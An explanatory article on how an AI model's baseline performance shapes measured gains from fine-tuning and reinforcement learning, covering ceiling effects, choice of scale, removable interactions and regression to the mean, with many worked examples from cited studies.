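# How the Effect of Training on an AI Model Depends on Its Starting Performance, and How Ceiling Effects Distort the Measurement

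## What it means for a training effect to depend on the starting level

Developers train AI language models in two broad phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions, solves mathematics problems, writes working code or declines dangerous requests. The same post-training procedure can raise one model's score by forty points and leave another's unchanged, and the size of the change often depends on the model's starting score.

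The baseline is the score, or the rate of some behaviour, before the training being studied. The gain is the score or rate after training minus the baseline, in percentage points. Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the limit of the scale in the direction of the change, so a model that answers 80% of questions correctly has 20 points of headroom for improvement. An effect of training is heterogeneous when its size differs between models, tasks, groups or prompts.

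A ceiling effect hides differences in ability because scores are close to the highest possible value, and a floor effect hides them because scores are close to the lowest. For example, two professional mathematicians of different ability would both get nearly full marks on an arithmetic test for ten-year-olds, and two ten-year-olds of different ability would both get close to zero on a graduate mathematics exam.

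### What the training does to a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts paired with good responses, often written by experts, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. This penalty is large for a response the model would almost never produce and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. A model can therefore learn from a response far beyond its current ability, though it will also copy any faults in the response.

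Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, an automatic check marks each one, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more probable. The check typically tests whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct, according to *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025). The pass rate of a prompt is the probability that a rollout on it succeeds, and researchers estimate it by drawing many rollouts and counting the successes. They need many because a model may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and may fail today at a task that it passed yesterday (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). If no rollout on a prompt ever succeeds, the algorithm has no successful response to reinforce.

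Safety training usually combines the two methods. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the common sequence as SFT on responses that comply with a safety specification, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on whether the final answer violates it. The result is often measured as a rate of bad behaviour, so the room for improvement is the distance down to zero. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests can improve by at most 3 percentage points, while one that complies with 60% can improve by up to 60.

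### Models, tasks and prompts

Suppose a developer measures a model's pass rate on every prompt of a test and sorts the prompts into groups that start at 10%, 50% and 90%. After training, the groups' pass rates are 25%, 70% and 94%, which are gains of 15, 20 and 4 points.

Two models with the same baseline can gain different amounts from training, even if this rule exactly determines the gain on every prompt for every model. A model with a baseline of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily gain more than other models do. Suppose two models both score 50% on the whole test. Model A has a pass rate of 50% on each prompt, so it gains 20 points. Model B has a pass rate of 10% on half the prompts, which gain 15 points, and 90% on the other half, which gain 4. Its overall gain is the average, 9.5 points, which is less than half of Model A's.

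It therefore matters what the baseline describes. Some studies compare the baselines of different models. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, fine-tuned three models on five code datasets and then asked them whether samples from the Linux kernel contained security flaws. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, started at 11.9%, and its five fine-tuned versions scored between 40.2% and 50.4%. Llama3.1-8B, from Meta, started at 50.6%, and all five of its versions scored lower, one of them at 1.3%. Only the model with the lower baseline improved, but random guessing would score 50% on this test. Qwen3-4B started so low because it declined to give a verdict on about two thirds of the samples, which were scored as errors, and fine-tuning mostly taught it to answer.

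Other studies hold the model fixed and compare tasks, or groups of people. In *More with Less*, Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model on many kinds of question about satellite and radar images. Its score for outlining objects from a verbal description rose from 27 to 68 on one benchmark, and its score for captioning radar images rose from 9 to 38. To compare tasks with different baselines, they divided each gain by the headroom. Across seven kinds of task, the rank correlation between baseline and this normalised gain was −0.71, so tasks with lower baselines tended to recover a larger share of their headroom.

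With seven data points, this is suggestive at best (p = 0.088). The tasks with low baselines also had training data from more varied sources. When Ailuro and colleagues removed some of the sources and kept the amount of training the same, 9 of the 11 affected scores fell. Questions about how a scene changes over time are another exception. The model started low on two such benchmarks, at 27 and 34, and training made it worse on both.

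Averages over tasks or groups can hide damage too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model against one kind of social bias worsens others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but separating ambiguous contexts from clear ones showed significant deterioration in the ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

At the finest level, the baseline is the model's performance on a single prompt. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) sampled up to 256 rollouts per mathematics problem from a base model and 64 from each trained version, and measured the gain as the change in each problem's pass rate. It focused on problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of rollouts. Even within that range, a low pass rate can have different causes. One of the base models often failed to finish with a final answer, and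 RL training corrected this, so part of the gain on many problems came from completing the response.

### Three limits called "ceiling"

The simplest limit on a gain is the end of the scale. A group of prompts that starts at 90% cannot gain more than 10 points, no matter how good the training or the test is. The group in the example gained only 4, and the end of the scale alone does not explain why it fell 6 points short of that maximum.

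The test itself may cap scores below 100%. If the automatic check wrongly rejects six of every hundred correct answers, perhaps because of unusual formatting, a model that answers every question correctly can expect to score only 94%, which the top group has already reached. Such faults are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a prominent programming test, are broken. Some reject working solutions because they enforce details that the prompt never mentioned. Others accept incomplete solutions, which may help to explain how leading models reached 80.3% when only about 70% of the tasks are sound.

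Questions that are too easy cause a different problem, because they leave almost no room for a better model to score higher. A test made up of them becomes saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as no longer reliably telling the top models apart. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images and found that 49.7% of the questions had an average accuracy above 90%. All 12 models failed another 695 questions, and human checkers found defects in 27.8% of those.

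There is also a limit to what a given training procedure can teach a given model, and it may be far below 100%. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) prepared several versions of small language models that differed in their earlier supervised training, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The task was to apply a sequence of two operations to a string of five digits: rotate the string by one place, and add three to its first digit.

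One version of the model Qwen3-1.7B could perform each operation perfectly when tested separately, but it never completed a mixed sequence in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Reinforcement learning left its score at 0%, even though it had the most room to improve. A version that had also been trained on 100 examples of mixed sequences improved from 6.4% to 45.2% after reinforcement learning, and one that had been trained on 300 improved from 75.1% to 98.8%.

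A model that scores 0% before training may still be able to learn, so two models with the same measured baseline can respond differently to training. A version of another model, Gemma-3-1B, also started at 0% on the held-out problems but rose to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once before reinforcement learning began. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start improving.

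Gains from training can also level off. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) studied pairs made of a vision model and a language model. One pair scored 0.142 after 10 passes through the training data, 0.216 after 100 and 0.215 after 300. The study's method predicts the score at which a pair will level off, but it does not reliably predict how much the pair will gain between 10 and 300 passes, because that depends on how close the pair is to its plateau after 10. With one language model, pairs with a higher predicted plateau gained more (a correlation of 0.89), but with another the correlation was negative because several of the best pairs had almost finished improving after 10 passes.

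### Four explanations for unequal gains

On their own, the three prompt groups' gains of 15, 20 and 4 points are compatible with all of the following explanations, and more than one may be true.

- The scale creates the difference. Training removed 17% of the failures in the bottom group and 40% in each of the others, so by that measure the top group did as well as any. Log-odds, a scale on which probabilities have no upper or lower limit, put the bottom group first.
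- Noise creates part of it. If the developer sorted the prompts after only a few rollouts, some landed in the bottom group through bad luck and would have scored higher on a second measurement without any training, a tendency known as regression to the mean.
- The test hides progress at the top, through faulty checks or a shortage of hard items.
- The model really did learn more from some prompts than from others. A prompt that it solves half the time supplies plenty of successes and failures to compare, and a prompt that it solves nine times in ten supplies few failures.

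Headroom alone can be a poor predictor of gain. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined a related technique that rewrites a model's instructions without changing the model itself. The rank correlation between headroom and gain was 0.047, close to zero. The kind of task also explained very little, about 0.3% of the variation in gain, so most of the variation must have had other causes.

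Which explanation is right affects where developers spend their training effort. *KARL* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents that search for information, gave its model 16 attempts at each training prompt before a round of reinforcement learning and discarded the prompts that the model always or never solved. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports the general idea of filtering prompts by difficulty. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if pre-training had left enough room for improvement and the training problems were at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard.

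But a model with a true pass rate of 5% on a prompt will fail all 16 attempts about 44% of the time, so a developer may discard prompts that the model can sometimes solve. After training, the KARL model could also solve some of the discarded prompts, so those prompts had not been too hard for it to learn to solve.

The starting level can also affect how good a training method appears. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that the fine-tuned models scored 27 points higher on average. Most of this advantage disappeared after the base models received a short round of training to make them equally familiar with the type of task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead, but for many of the other models, the low baseline had made fine-tuning look more effective than it was.

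The opposite mistake is to dismiss a small gain on a strong model. As a test nears saturation, only its hardest tasks remain unsolved, and Anthropic warns that a large improvement in capability may then raise the score only slightly. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests did not capture improvements on longer and more complex tasks. In Qu's experiment, one version of Gemma-3-1B gained 2.9 points, rising from 96.0% to 98.9%, while the Qwen version that started at 6.4% gained 38.8. Training nevertheless cut the Gemma version's failure rate from one in 25 attempts to about one in 90.

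## How the choice of scale decides which model improved most

Qu's Qwen version that started at 6.4% improved about thirteen times as much in percentage points as the Gemma version that started near the ceiling. But training removed 72% of the Gemma version's failures and 41% of the Qwen version's, so the Gemma version improved more by that measure, which is also correct.

### Five ways to state a gain

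Let p₀ be the baseline and p₁ the score after training, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

- Gain in percentage points: 100 × (p₁ − p₀).
- Relative change: (p₁ − p₀) / p₀. A rise from 10% to 20% is a relative change of +100%.
- Share of errors removed: (e₀ − e₁) / e₀, where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates before and after training.
- Share of headroom closed: (p₁ − p₀) / (m − p₀), where m is the highest possible score.
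- Change in log-odds: ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a 50% success rate, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and they grow without limit as the success rate approaches 100%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

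When the score is a success rate that can reach 100%, the share of errors removed equals the share of headroom closed. The error rate and the headroom are both 1 − p, so when the success rate rises from p₀ to p₁, both shares are (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀). The shares differ if the highest possible score is below 100%. If faulty checks cap the score at 94%, a rise from 90% to 92% removes 20% of the recorded errors but closes half of the real headroom.

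A rate of bad behaviour cannot fall below zero, so the share of headroom closed is the relative reduction, (p₀ − p₁) / p₀. A fall from 60% to 30% and a fall from 4% to 2% both close half the headroom.

### What a bounded scale does on its own

Suppose that training raises the log-odds of success by exactly 1 for every model, whatever its baseline.

| Baseline | After training | Gain in points | Relative change | Headroom closed |
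|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 | +132% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | +46.2% | 46.2% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | +6.7% | 60.7% |
| 98% | 99.25% | 1.25 | +1.3% | 62.7% |

The gain in points is largest for models that start in the middle of the range. As the starting score rises, the relative change falls and the share of headroom closed grows. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that this training helped weak, middling or strong models most, depending on the scale.

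The pattern in points follows from the curve that turns log-odds into probability. If x is the log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the slope of this curve is dp/dx = p(1 − p). For a small shift s in log-odds, therefore,

gain ≈ s × p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.02 at 98%. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds therefore adds about 2.5 points at 50%, 0.9 at 10% or 90%, and 0.2 at 98%. Larger shifts produce unequal gains at 10% and 90% because the slope changes along the way. The curve gets steeper as a model improves from 10% and flatter as it improves from 90%, so the gains in the table are 13.2 and 6.1 points rather than 9 each.

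On a bounded scale, gains are smaller near both ends even if training has the same underlying effect on every prompt. Three groups of prompts that started at 10%, 50% and 90% gained 15, 20 and 4 points. The log-odds shift that takes 50% to 70% would take 10% to 20.6% and 90% to 95.5%, gains of 10.6, 20 and 5.5 points. The scale would therefore produce most of this pattern anyway. That leaves about 4 extra points in the lowest group and a shortfall of 1.5 points in the highest to explain.

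The scoring rule can also change how much one model appears to improve relative to another. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 842 professional tasks, with and without written instructions called skills. This involved no training, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper scored each run loosely, as the share of a task's requirements that the agent met, and strictly, as a pass only if the agent met all of them. Skills raised the loose scores by a similar amount for every agent (5.1 to 7.4 points), but they raised the strict scores by 5.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19.2 for the much stronger Opus 4.8.

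Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models turn skills into far larger gains. I'd expect much of that difference from the scoring rule.

If an agent meets each of k requirements independently with probability q, its strict score is q to the power k. With the loose score as q and k set to 5.8, the lowest and highest loose scores, 70.0% and 85.7%, become 12.6% and 40.9%, which match the lowest and highest strict scores. A six-point rise in the loose score adds about 5 points to the strict score if the loose score goes from 64.0% to 70.0%, and about 14 points if it goes from 79.7% to 85.7%.

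### Two models, the same training

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two base models (models that had not yet been post-trained) the same reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They ran the training 12 times per model with different random seeds. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.01 to 49.77 on average, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.87 to 21.12.

Llama improved more than Qwen on three of the four scales. It gained 10.25 points against Qwen's 7.76, 0.79 in log-odds against 0.31, and 94% relative to its starting score against 18%. But Qwen closed 13.4% of its headroom, the gap between its starting score and the maximum, while Llama closed 11.5%.

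The change in log-odds is the sum of ln(p₁/p₀), which measures the relative increase in the success rate, and ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), which measures the relative decrease in the failure rate. These terms are 0.17 and 0.14 for Qwen, and 0.66 and 0.12 for Llama. Llama's lead in log-odds therefore comes entirely from nearly doubling a low success rate.

Random variation between training runs also affects the comparison. Liang and colleagues give 95% intervals of 7.28 to 8.25 points for Qwen's gain and 7.75 to 12.33 for Llama's. These intervals overlap both in points and as a share of the headroom. They are far apart in log-odds, so Llama's lead on that scale is the most secure of the three results.

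Both scores are averages, though. Liang and colleagues averaged 12 benchmarks within mathematics, logic and science, then averaged the three subjects. The change in the log-odds of an average can understate the changes on the individual benchmarks. For example, a model that scores 10% on half its benchmarks and 90% on the rest averages 50%. Adding 1 to its log-odds on every benchmark raises the average to only 59.6%, which increases the log-odds of the average by just 0.39.

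Qwen's scores after training ranged from 14% to 91%, and Llama's from 0% to 47%, so this problem affects Qwen more. A rough correction using p(1 − p) for each benchmark raises Qwen's change to about 0.40 and Llama's to about 0.88, so Llama's is still larger. The change can't be calculated exactly for every benchmark, because Llama still scored 0% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 after training, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

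### Differences that another scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for example when training helps one model more than another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that psychologists were drawing conclusions from interactions that existed only on their chosen scale.

He imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall falls over time in both conditions, but it falls more in condition 2. The researcher observes only the probability of a correct answer and must infer the quality of the stored information from it, so the larger fall may not mean that people forget faster in condition 2.

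Loftus drew four increasing curves that could connect the two and applied each to the same data. With the straight line and one of the curves that flatten towards the top, quality also falls faster in condition 2. With a second flattening curve, the losses are equal, and with a third, quality falls faster in condition 1.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h.

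An interaction is removable if switching the outcome to some other increasing scale makes it disappear. The difference between Qwen's and Llama's gains is removable. Llama rose from 10.87 to 21.12 and Qwen from 42.01 to 49.77. These ranges don't overlap, so a new scale can stretch or shrink each one independently. Some scales make the two gains equal, and others put either model ahead by any margin.

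Crossover interactions survive, because an increasing scale can change distances but never the order of scores. There are two cases:

- Training raises one model and lowers another. A rise remains a rise on every increasing scale, and a fall remains a fall.
- The weaker model overtakes the stronger one. Suppose that model X climbs from 40% to 75% while model Y climbs from 60% to 70%. X's climb contains the whole of Y's climb, plus the stretches from 40% to 60% and from 70% to 75%. It is therefore the larger gain on every increasing scale.

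If two models start at the same score, such as 40%, the one that ends higher has gained more on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore recommend matching groups on initial performance where possible, and otherwise checking whether a result holds on several plausible scales.

Even if training affects two models differently on every scale, that doesn't explain why the effects differ. Zibaeirad and Vieira's fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score and lowered Llama3.1-8B's, a difference that no rescaling can undo, but Qwen3-4B improved mostly because it stopped declining to answer.

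The comparison is harder when one model improves and the other appears not to change. In theory, no rescaling can remove this difference either, since zero change is zero on every scale. But researchers can rarely show that a change is exactly zero, so Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable". A test is especially likely to miss a small improvement when a model scores near the ceiling.

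With at least three models and three amounts of training, an interaction can be impossible to remove even if no lines cross. Loftus illustrates this with a table of nine hypothetical scores, which could represent the following models:

| | No training | Some training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Model Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model R | 50% | 70% | 90% |

No scale can make every score the sum of the model's own level and a fixed amount for the training. R with some training beats Q with more training (70% against 65%), and Q with no training beats P with some (45% against 35%). If such a scale existed, adding these two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides would imply that R with no training beats P with more training. But R with no training scores 50%, and P with more training scores 55%. Measurement theorists call this test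 double cancellation.

Few psychologists seem to understand this argument. Wagenmakers and colleagues asked 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors, to judge conclusions drawn from invented experiments, and only 4 correctly identified the removable interaction. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the issue. They also classified just 4 of 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable, although nearly half lacked the statistics needed for a definite classification.

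### Probability or log-odds?

Economists and psychologists have tended to give opposite answers about which scale to use. The dispute concerns logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up effects in log-odds. In *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, Ai and Norton (2003) pointed out that the interaction coefficient in such a model is not the interaction in probability and can even have the opposite sign. In *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, Norton, Wang and Ai report that none of 72 economics articles using interaction terms in nonlinear models interpreted the coefficient correctly.

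Their formulas show what happens when the interaction in log-odds is zero. If training has effect β₁ and a model's initial ability has effect β₂, the interaction in probability is

β₁β₂ × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If both effects are positive, this is positive below 50% and negative above it, so the same training will seem to help stronger models more on a hard test and weaker models more on an easy one.

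*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) calls an interaction mechanical if it arises only from the curvature of the scale, and conceptual if the factors really influence each other. Its example is a programme that texts parents when a student misses homework. A school that wants to know how many more students will get an A should use probabilities, because a student who was going to get an A anyway cannot add to that number. A researcher who treats grades as a proxy for involvement in class should use the log-odds coefficient, because the texts may make even an A student more involved.

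This advice assumes that an unobserved quantity, such as involvement, produces the outcome through a logistic curve. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) think researchers should state this assumption openly. In their simulated example, a mentoring programme cuts the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote employees and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site employees. The on-site reduction is larger in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but the remote reduction is larger in relative terms (76% against 30%) and in log-odds.

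A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible right now should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects the unusually high on-site quitting rate to pass but the effects of mentoring on job dissatisfaction to last, it might do better to mentor the remote workers. Wagenmakers and colleagues are more sceptical that a single correct scale can be found, because any psychological quantity may itself be a curved function of some deeper process.

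For AI training, the choice likewise depends on the question:

- Points answer how many more tasks in a hundred the model will complete, provided that the test resembles its actual work.
- Relative change answers how many times more often a rare success occurs, or what fraction of bad behaviour remains.
- The share of errors removed answers how much less work people will have in catching and repairing failures.
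- The share of headroom closed answers how far the model has moved towards a known limit.
- Log-odds answer whether training shifted an underlying ability equally, if ability produces success through a logistic curve. Item response theory, a family of models for analysing tests, often makes this assumption.

### Dividing by the headroom

Physics-education researchers have long used the share of headroom closed, which they call normalised gain. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake gives the example of a class whose average rises from 44% to 63%, which is 19 of a possible 56 points, or a normalised gain of 0.34. According to *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019), Hake designed the measure to be independent of the initial score, but researchers disagree about whether it is.

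AI researchers have adopted it for the same purpose. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports it next to the pass rate, and *SkillBuffBench* (2026) states that it makes configurations with different baselines comparable. They are comparable only if equally effective help removes the same share of errors at every baseline. If such help instead raises the log-odds by the same amount at every baseline, the share of headroom closed rises from 15% at a baseline of 10% to 63% at a baseline of 98%, as in the table above.

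*ConlangBench* (2026) uses the measure more cautiously. It trained a model to translate invented languages and found that scores for different categories of language improved along different curves. The differences remained after dividing each gain by the headroom, so training did not close the same share of headroom for every category, and a ceiling effect could not be the whole explanation. Some other explanations based on scale remain possible.

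Normalised gain is most persuasive when it is higher for the model with the lower baseline. If that model closes a larger share of its headroom, it must also have gained more in points, in relative terms and in log-odds. This lends some weight to the negative correlation that Ailuro and colleagues found between baseline and normalised gain, although their sample was small.

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on its own correct solutions to programming puzzles and tested whether it improved most on one kind of puzzle where it was weak. He compared the share of headroom closed on those puzzles with the share closed on an easier kind and on a control kind with a similarly low baseline. If a low baseline alone explained the improvement, the model should have improved just as much on the control puzzles. Because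 the model started at similar levels on those puzzles and the ones where it was weak, comparing the two also depends much less on the scale.

In the first round of training, the model closed 11.1% of the headroom on the weak puzzles, 7.4% on the easier ones and 5.3% on the control puzzles. The order was the same on a harder set of puzzles (8.2%, 5.9% and 4.7%). In the second round, the order reversed on the harder set (4.4%, 6.2% and 9.8%), and the weak puzzles' small lead on the original set came from a single task. These figures come from one random seed, and Strozzi treats the first-round pattern as temporary.

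Strozzi also describes the model's overall gains as following the remaining headroom. Before this training, the model solved 46.0% of tasks in the easier set at least once in eight attempts. Across four training runs, that share rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. The first gain closed 13% of the gap to 100%. Closing another 13% would have added about 6.2 points, so the gains slowed much more than distance from 100% can explain. He argues that the relevant limit is lower, around the 68.0% that the model could solve in 64 attempts before this training. Even against that limit, the share of the gap closed fell from 33% to 13%, although the second-round gain is small enough to be mostly noise.

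A more basic flaw is that normalised gain exaggerates losses near the ceiling. A fall from 40% to 35% is a normalised loss of 8%, while a fall from 98% to 90% is a loss of 400%. Gains can never exceed 100%, so one loss near the ceiling can outweigh several improvements. If three tasks each close half their headroom and a fourth falls from 98% to 90%, the average is −62.5%. After a perfect initial score, any loss is infinite, as *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) notes. That study avoids the problem by averaging the scores first and calculating one normalised gain from them. *Practitioner's guide to social network analysis* (2018) warns that large drops can still distort the result and recommends also examining the distribution of individual gains.

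Marx and Cummings proposed another fix, called normalised change, which divides a loss by the baseline, the most that a student or model could lose. The fall from 98% to 90% then counts as −8%. However, this method gives gains near the ceiling far more weight than losses. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as +50% and a fall from 98% to 97% as −1%, so a model whose score was equally likely to rise or fall by a point would show an average improvement of about 24%.

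## How sampling noise makes weak starters appear to improve

Random variation can produce a gain in plain percentage points even when nothing is wrong with the scale. This happens when a developer selects prompts by their measured scores and then measures the same prompts again.

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 10% on each of 1,000 prompts, and the developer draws 8 rollouts per prompt. The model fails all 8 rollouts on a given prompt with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so about 430 prompts score 0%. Another 383 have one success and score 12.5%, and the other 187 average about 28%. The developer then draws 8 new rollouts per prompt without training the model, and all three groups score about 10%. The apparently hardest group has gained 10 points and the apparently easiest has lost 18, although the average over all the prompts has stayed the same.

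This is regression to the mean. The prompts that scored 0% did so through bad luck, which did not carry over to the new rollouts. The reverse happens near the ceiling. A model with a true pass rate of 90% on a prompt will pass all 8 rollouts 43% of the time, so a group of prompts chosen for perfect scores will seem to get worse.

### The slope that noise produces

If training has no effect, a prompt's true pass rate X is the same before and after it. The measured baseline is then x₁ = X + e₁ and the follow-up score is x₂ = X + e₂, where the sampling errors e₁ and e₂ average zero and are uncorrelated with X and with each other. We fit a straight line to the gains, x₂ − x₁, with the measured baseline x₁ on the horizontal axis.

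1. The gain is x₂ − x₁ = e₂ − e₁, because the true pass rate cancels out.
2. The baseline contains e₁ and the gain contains −e₁, and they have nothing else in common. Their covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, is therefore −δ², where δ² is the variance of e₁.
3. The slope of the line is this covariance divided by the variance of the baseline, which is σ² + δ², where σ² is the variance of the true pass rates.

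slope = −δ² / (σ² + δ²)

If training has no effect, or adds the same number of points to every prompt, the slope of measured gain against measured baseline is minus the share of baseline variance that comes from error. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) gives the general formula. If the true gain changes by β points for each extra point of true baseline, the measured slope is (βσ² − δ²) / (σ² + δ²), where σ² is the variance of the true baseline and δ² is the variance of the error.

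For a pass rate measured with n rollouts, the error variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true pass rate. If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, sampling error accounts for 2/(n + 2) of the variance in measured pass rates, which is 20% with 8 rollouts, 6% with 32 and 1.5% with 128. With 8 rollouts, the slope of the change against the first measurement is therefore −0.2. Prompts that failed every time have a true pass rate of 10% on average, so they gain an average of 10 points on the second measurement, while prompts that passed every time lose 10.

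An error of this size could overturn the comparison of the three prompt groups that started at 10%, 50% and 90% and gained 15, 20 and 4 points. If the developer had used the same 8 rollouts both to sort the prompts and to measure their baselines, and the true pass rates were spread evenly, the groups' true baselines would be about 18%, 50% and 82%, and their true gains would be about 7, 20 and 12 points. The bottom group would then have the smallest gain in log-odds instead of the largest.

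The error share also depends on how much the prompts' true pass rates differ. Among hard prompts whose true pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, 8 rollouts per prompt give an error share of about 76%. Sampling error matters much less in comparisons between whole models. A model that scores 50% on 500 questions has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, and if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, error makes up about 2% of the variance. Regression to the mean is therefore mostly a problem for studies of individual prompts or small groups of prompts.

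### Is the baseline correlated with itself?

Medical researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, blood pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest readings, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more effective in those patients. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reports that the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

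One common diagnosis is mathematical coupling, which occurs when one variable is part of another. The gain is the follow-up minus the baseline, so comparing the gain with the baseline compares the baseline partly with itself. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the resulting correlation:

(r s₁ − s₀) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2 r s₀ s₁)

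Here r is the correlation between baseline and follow-up, and s₀ and s₁ are their standard deviations. If the two scores are unrelated and have equal standard deviations, r is 0 and the formula gives a correlation between baseline and gain of −1/√2, or about −0.71. A researcher could therefore find a strong negative correlation between baseline and gain in two columns of random numbers.

Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, reply that coupling of the true values is only a matter of notation. The follow-up equals the baseline plus the gain, so one could equally call the correlation between baseline and follow-up coupled. They attribute the harm to the measurement error e₁, which enters the baseline and the gain with opposite signs.

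I think Chong and colleagues are right about this, and it affects which test a researcher should use. A popular test shuffles the follow-up scores among the prompts and checks whether the real correlation is stronger than the shuffled one. But if follow-up scores were unrelated to baselines for reasons other than noise, training would have erased every initial difference between the prompts. As Fontanari and Santos point out, that would be an extreme case of an effect that depends on the baseline (β = −1), so the shuffled scores can't represent the absence of such an effect. The right comparison is with the slope that noise alone would produce, −δ²/(σ² + δ²).

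### Prompts that a model supposedly cannot learn

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, reported that reinforcement learning fails on many hard prompts even when it has correct answers to reinforce. They called a prompt hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10%. They called a hard prompt unlearnable if at least one rollout during training was correct but the trained model still succeeded in fewer than 10% of 32 rollouts. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the prompts that met this definition every time. By this measure, 30.2% of the hard prompts were unlearnable for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

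When Chen and colleagues gave every prompt exactly one correct rollout in eight, reusing earlier successes where necessary, the unlearnable prompts still lagged behind the learnable ones, so a shortage of correct answers did not seem to be the reason. They also compared gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt's correct rollouts moves the model's parameters. The gradients of unlearnable prompts had little in common with those of other prompts, and they inferred that the model represents these problems badly.

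A prompt whose final score is below 10% counts as unlearnable even if it rose from 1% to 8%. The label is also noisy. With 32 rollouts, a prompt whose true final pass rate is 15% will score below 10% about 27% of the time, and one whose true rate is 8% will score above 10% about 25% of the time. Requiring a score below 10% in several runs makes it less likely that the first prompt is labeled unlearnable, but more likely that the second escapes the label. If the second prompt's true rate is 8% after every run, it will score below 10% in every run only 42% of the time with three runs, and 24% of the time with five.

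Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 mathematics prompts, using five training runs and 8 rollouts per prompt. They kept the groups that Chen and colleagues had published, so luck in the original sorting did not affect the new measurements. Per 100 training steps, the success rate rose by 38.0 points on the easy prompts, 11.2 on the learnable ones and 4.2 on the unlearnable ones (95% interval 2.6 to 5.9). The prompts labelled unlearnable therefore improved, at a little over a third of the rate of the learnable ones.

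Some of the remaining gap may come from measuring gains in percentage points. Near zero, a small shift in log-odds produces a gain roughly proportional to the starting rate. If the unlearnable prompts started at 2% and the learnable ones at 6%, the same small shift would raise the rate on the learnable prompts almost three times as much.

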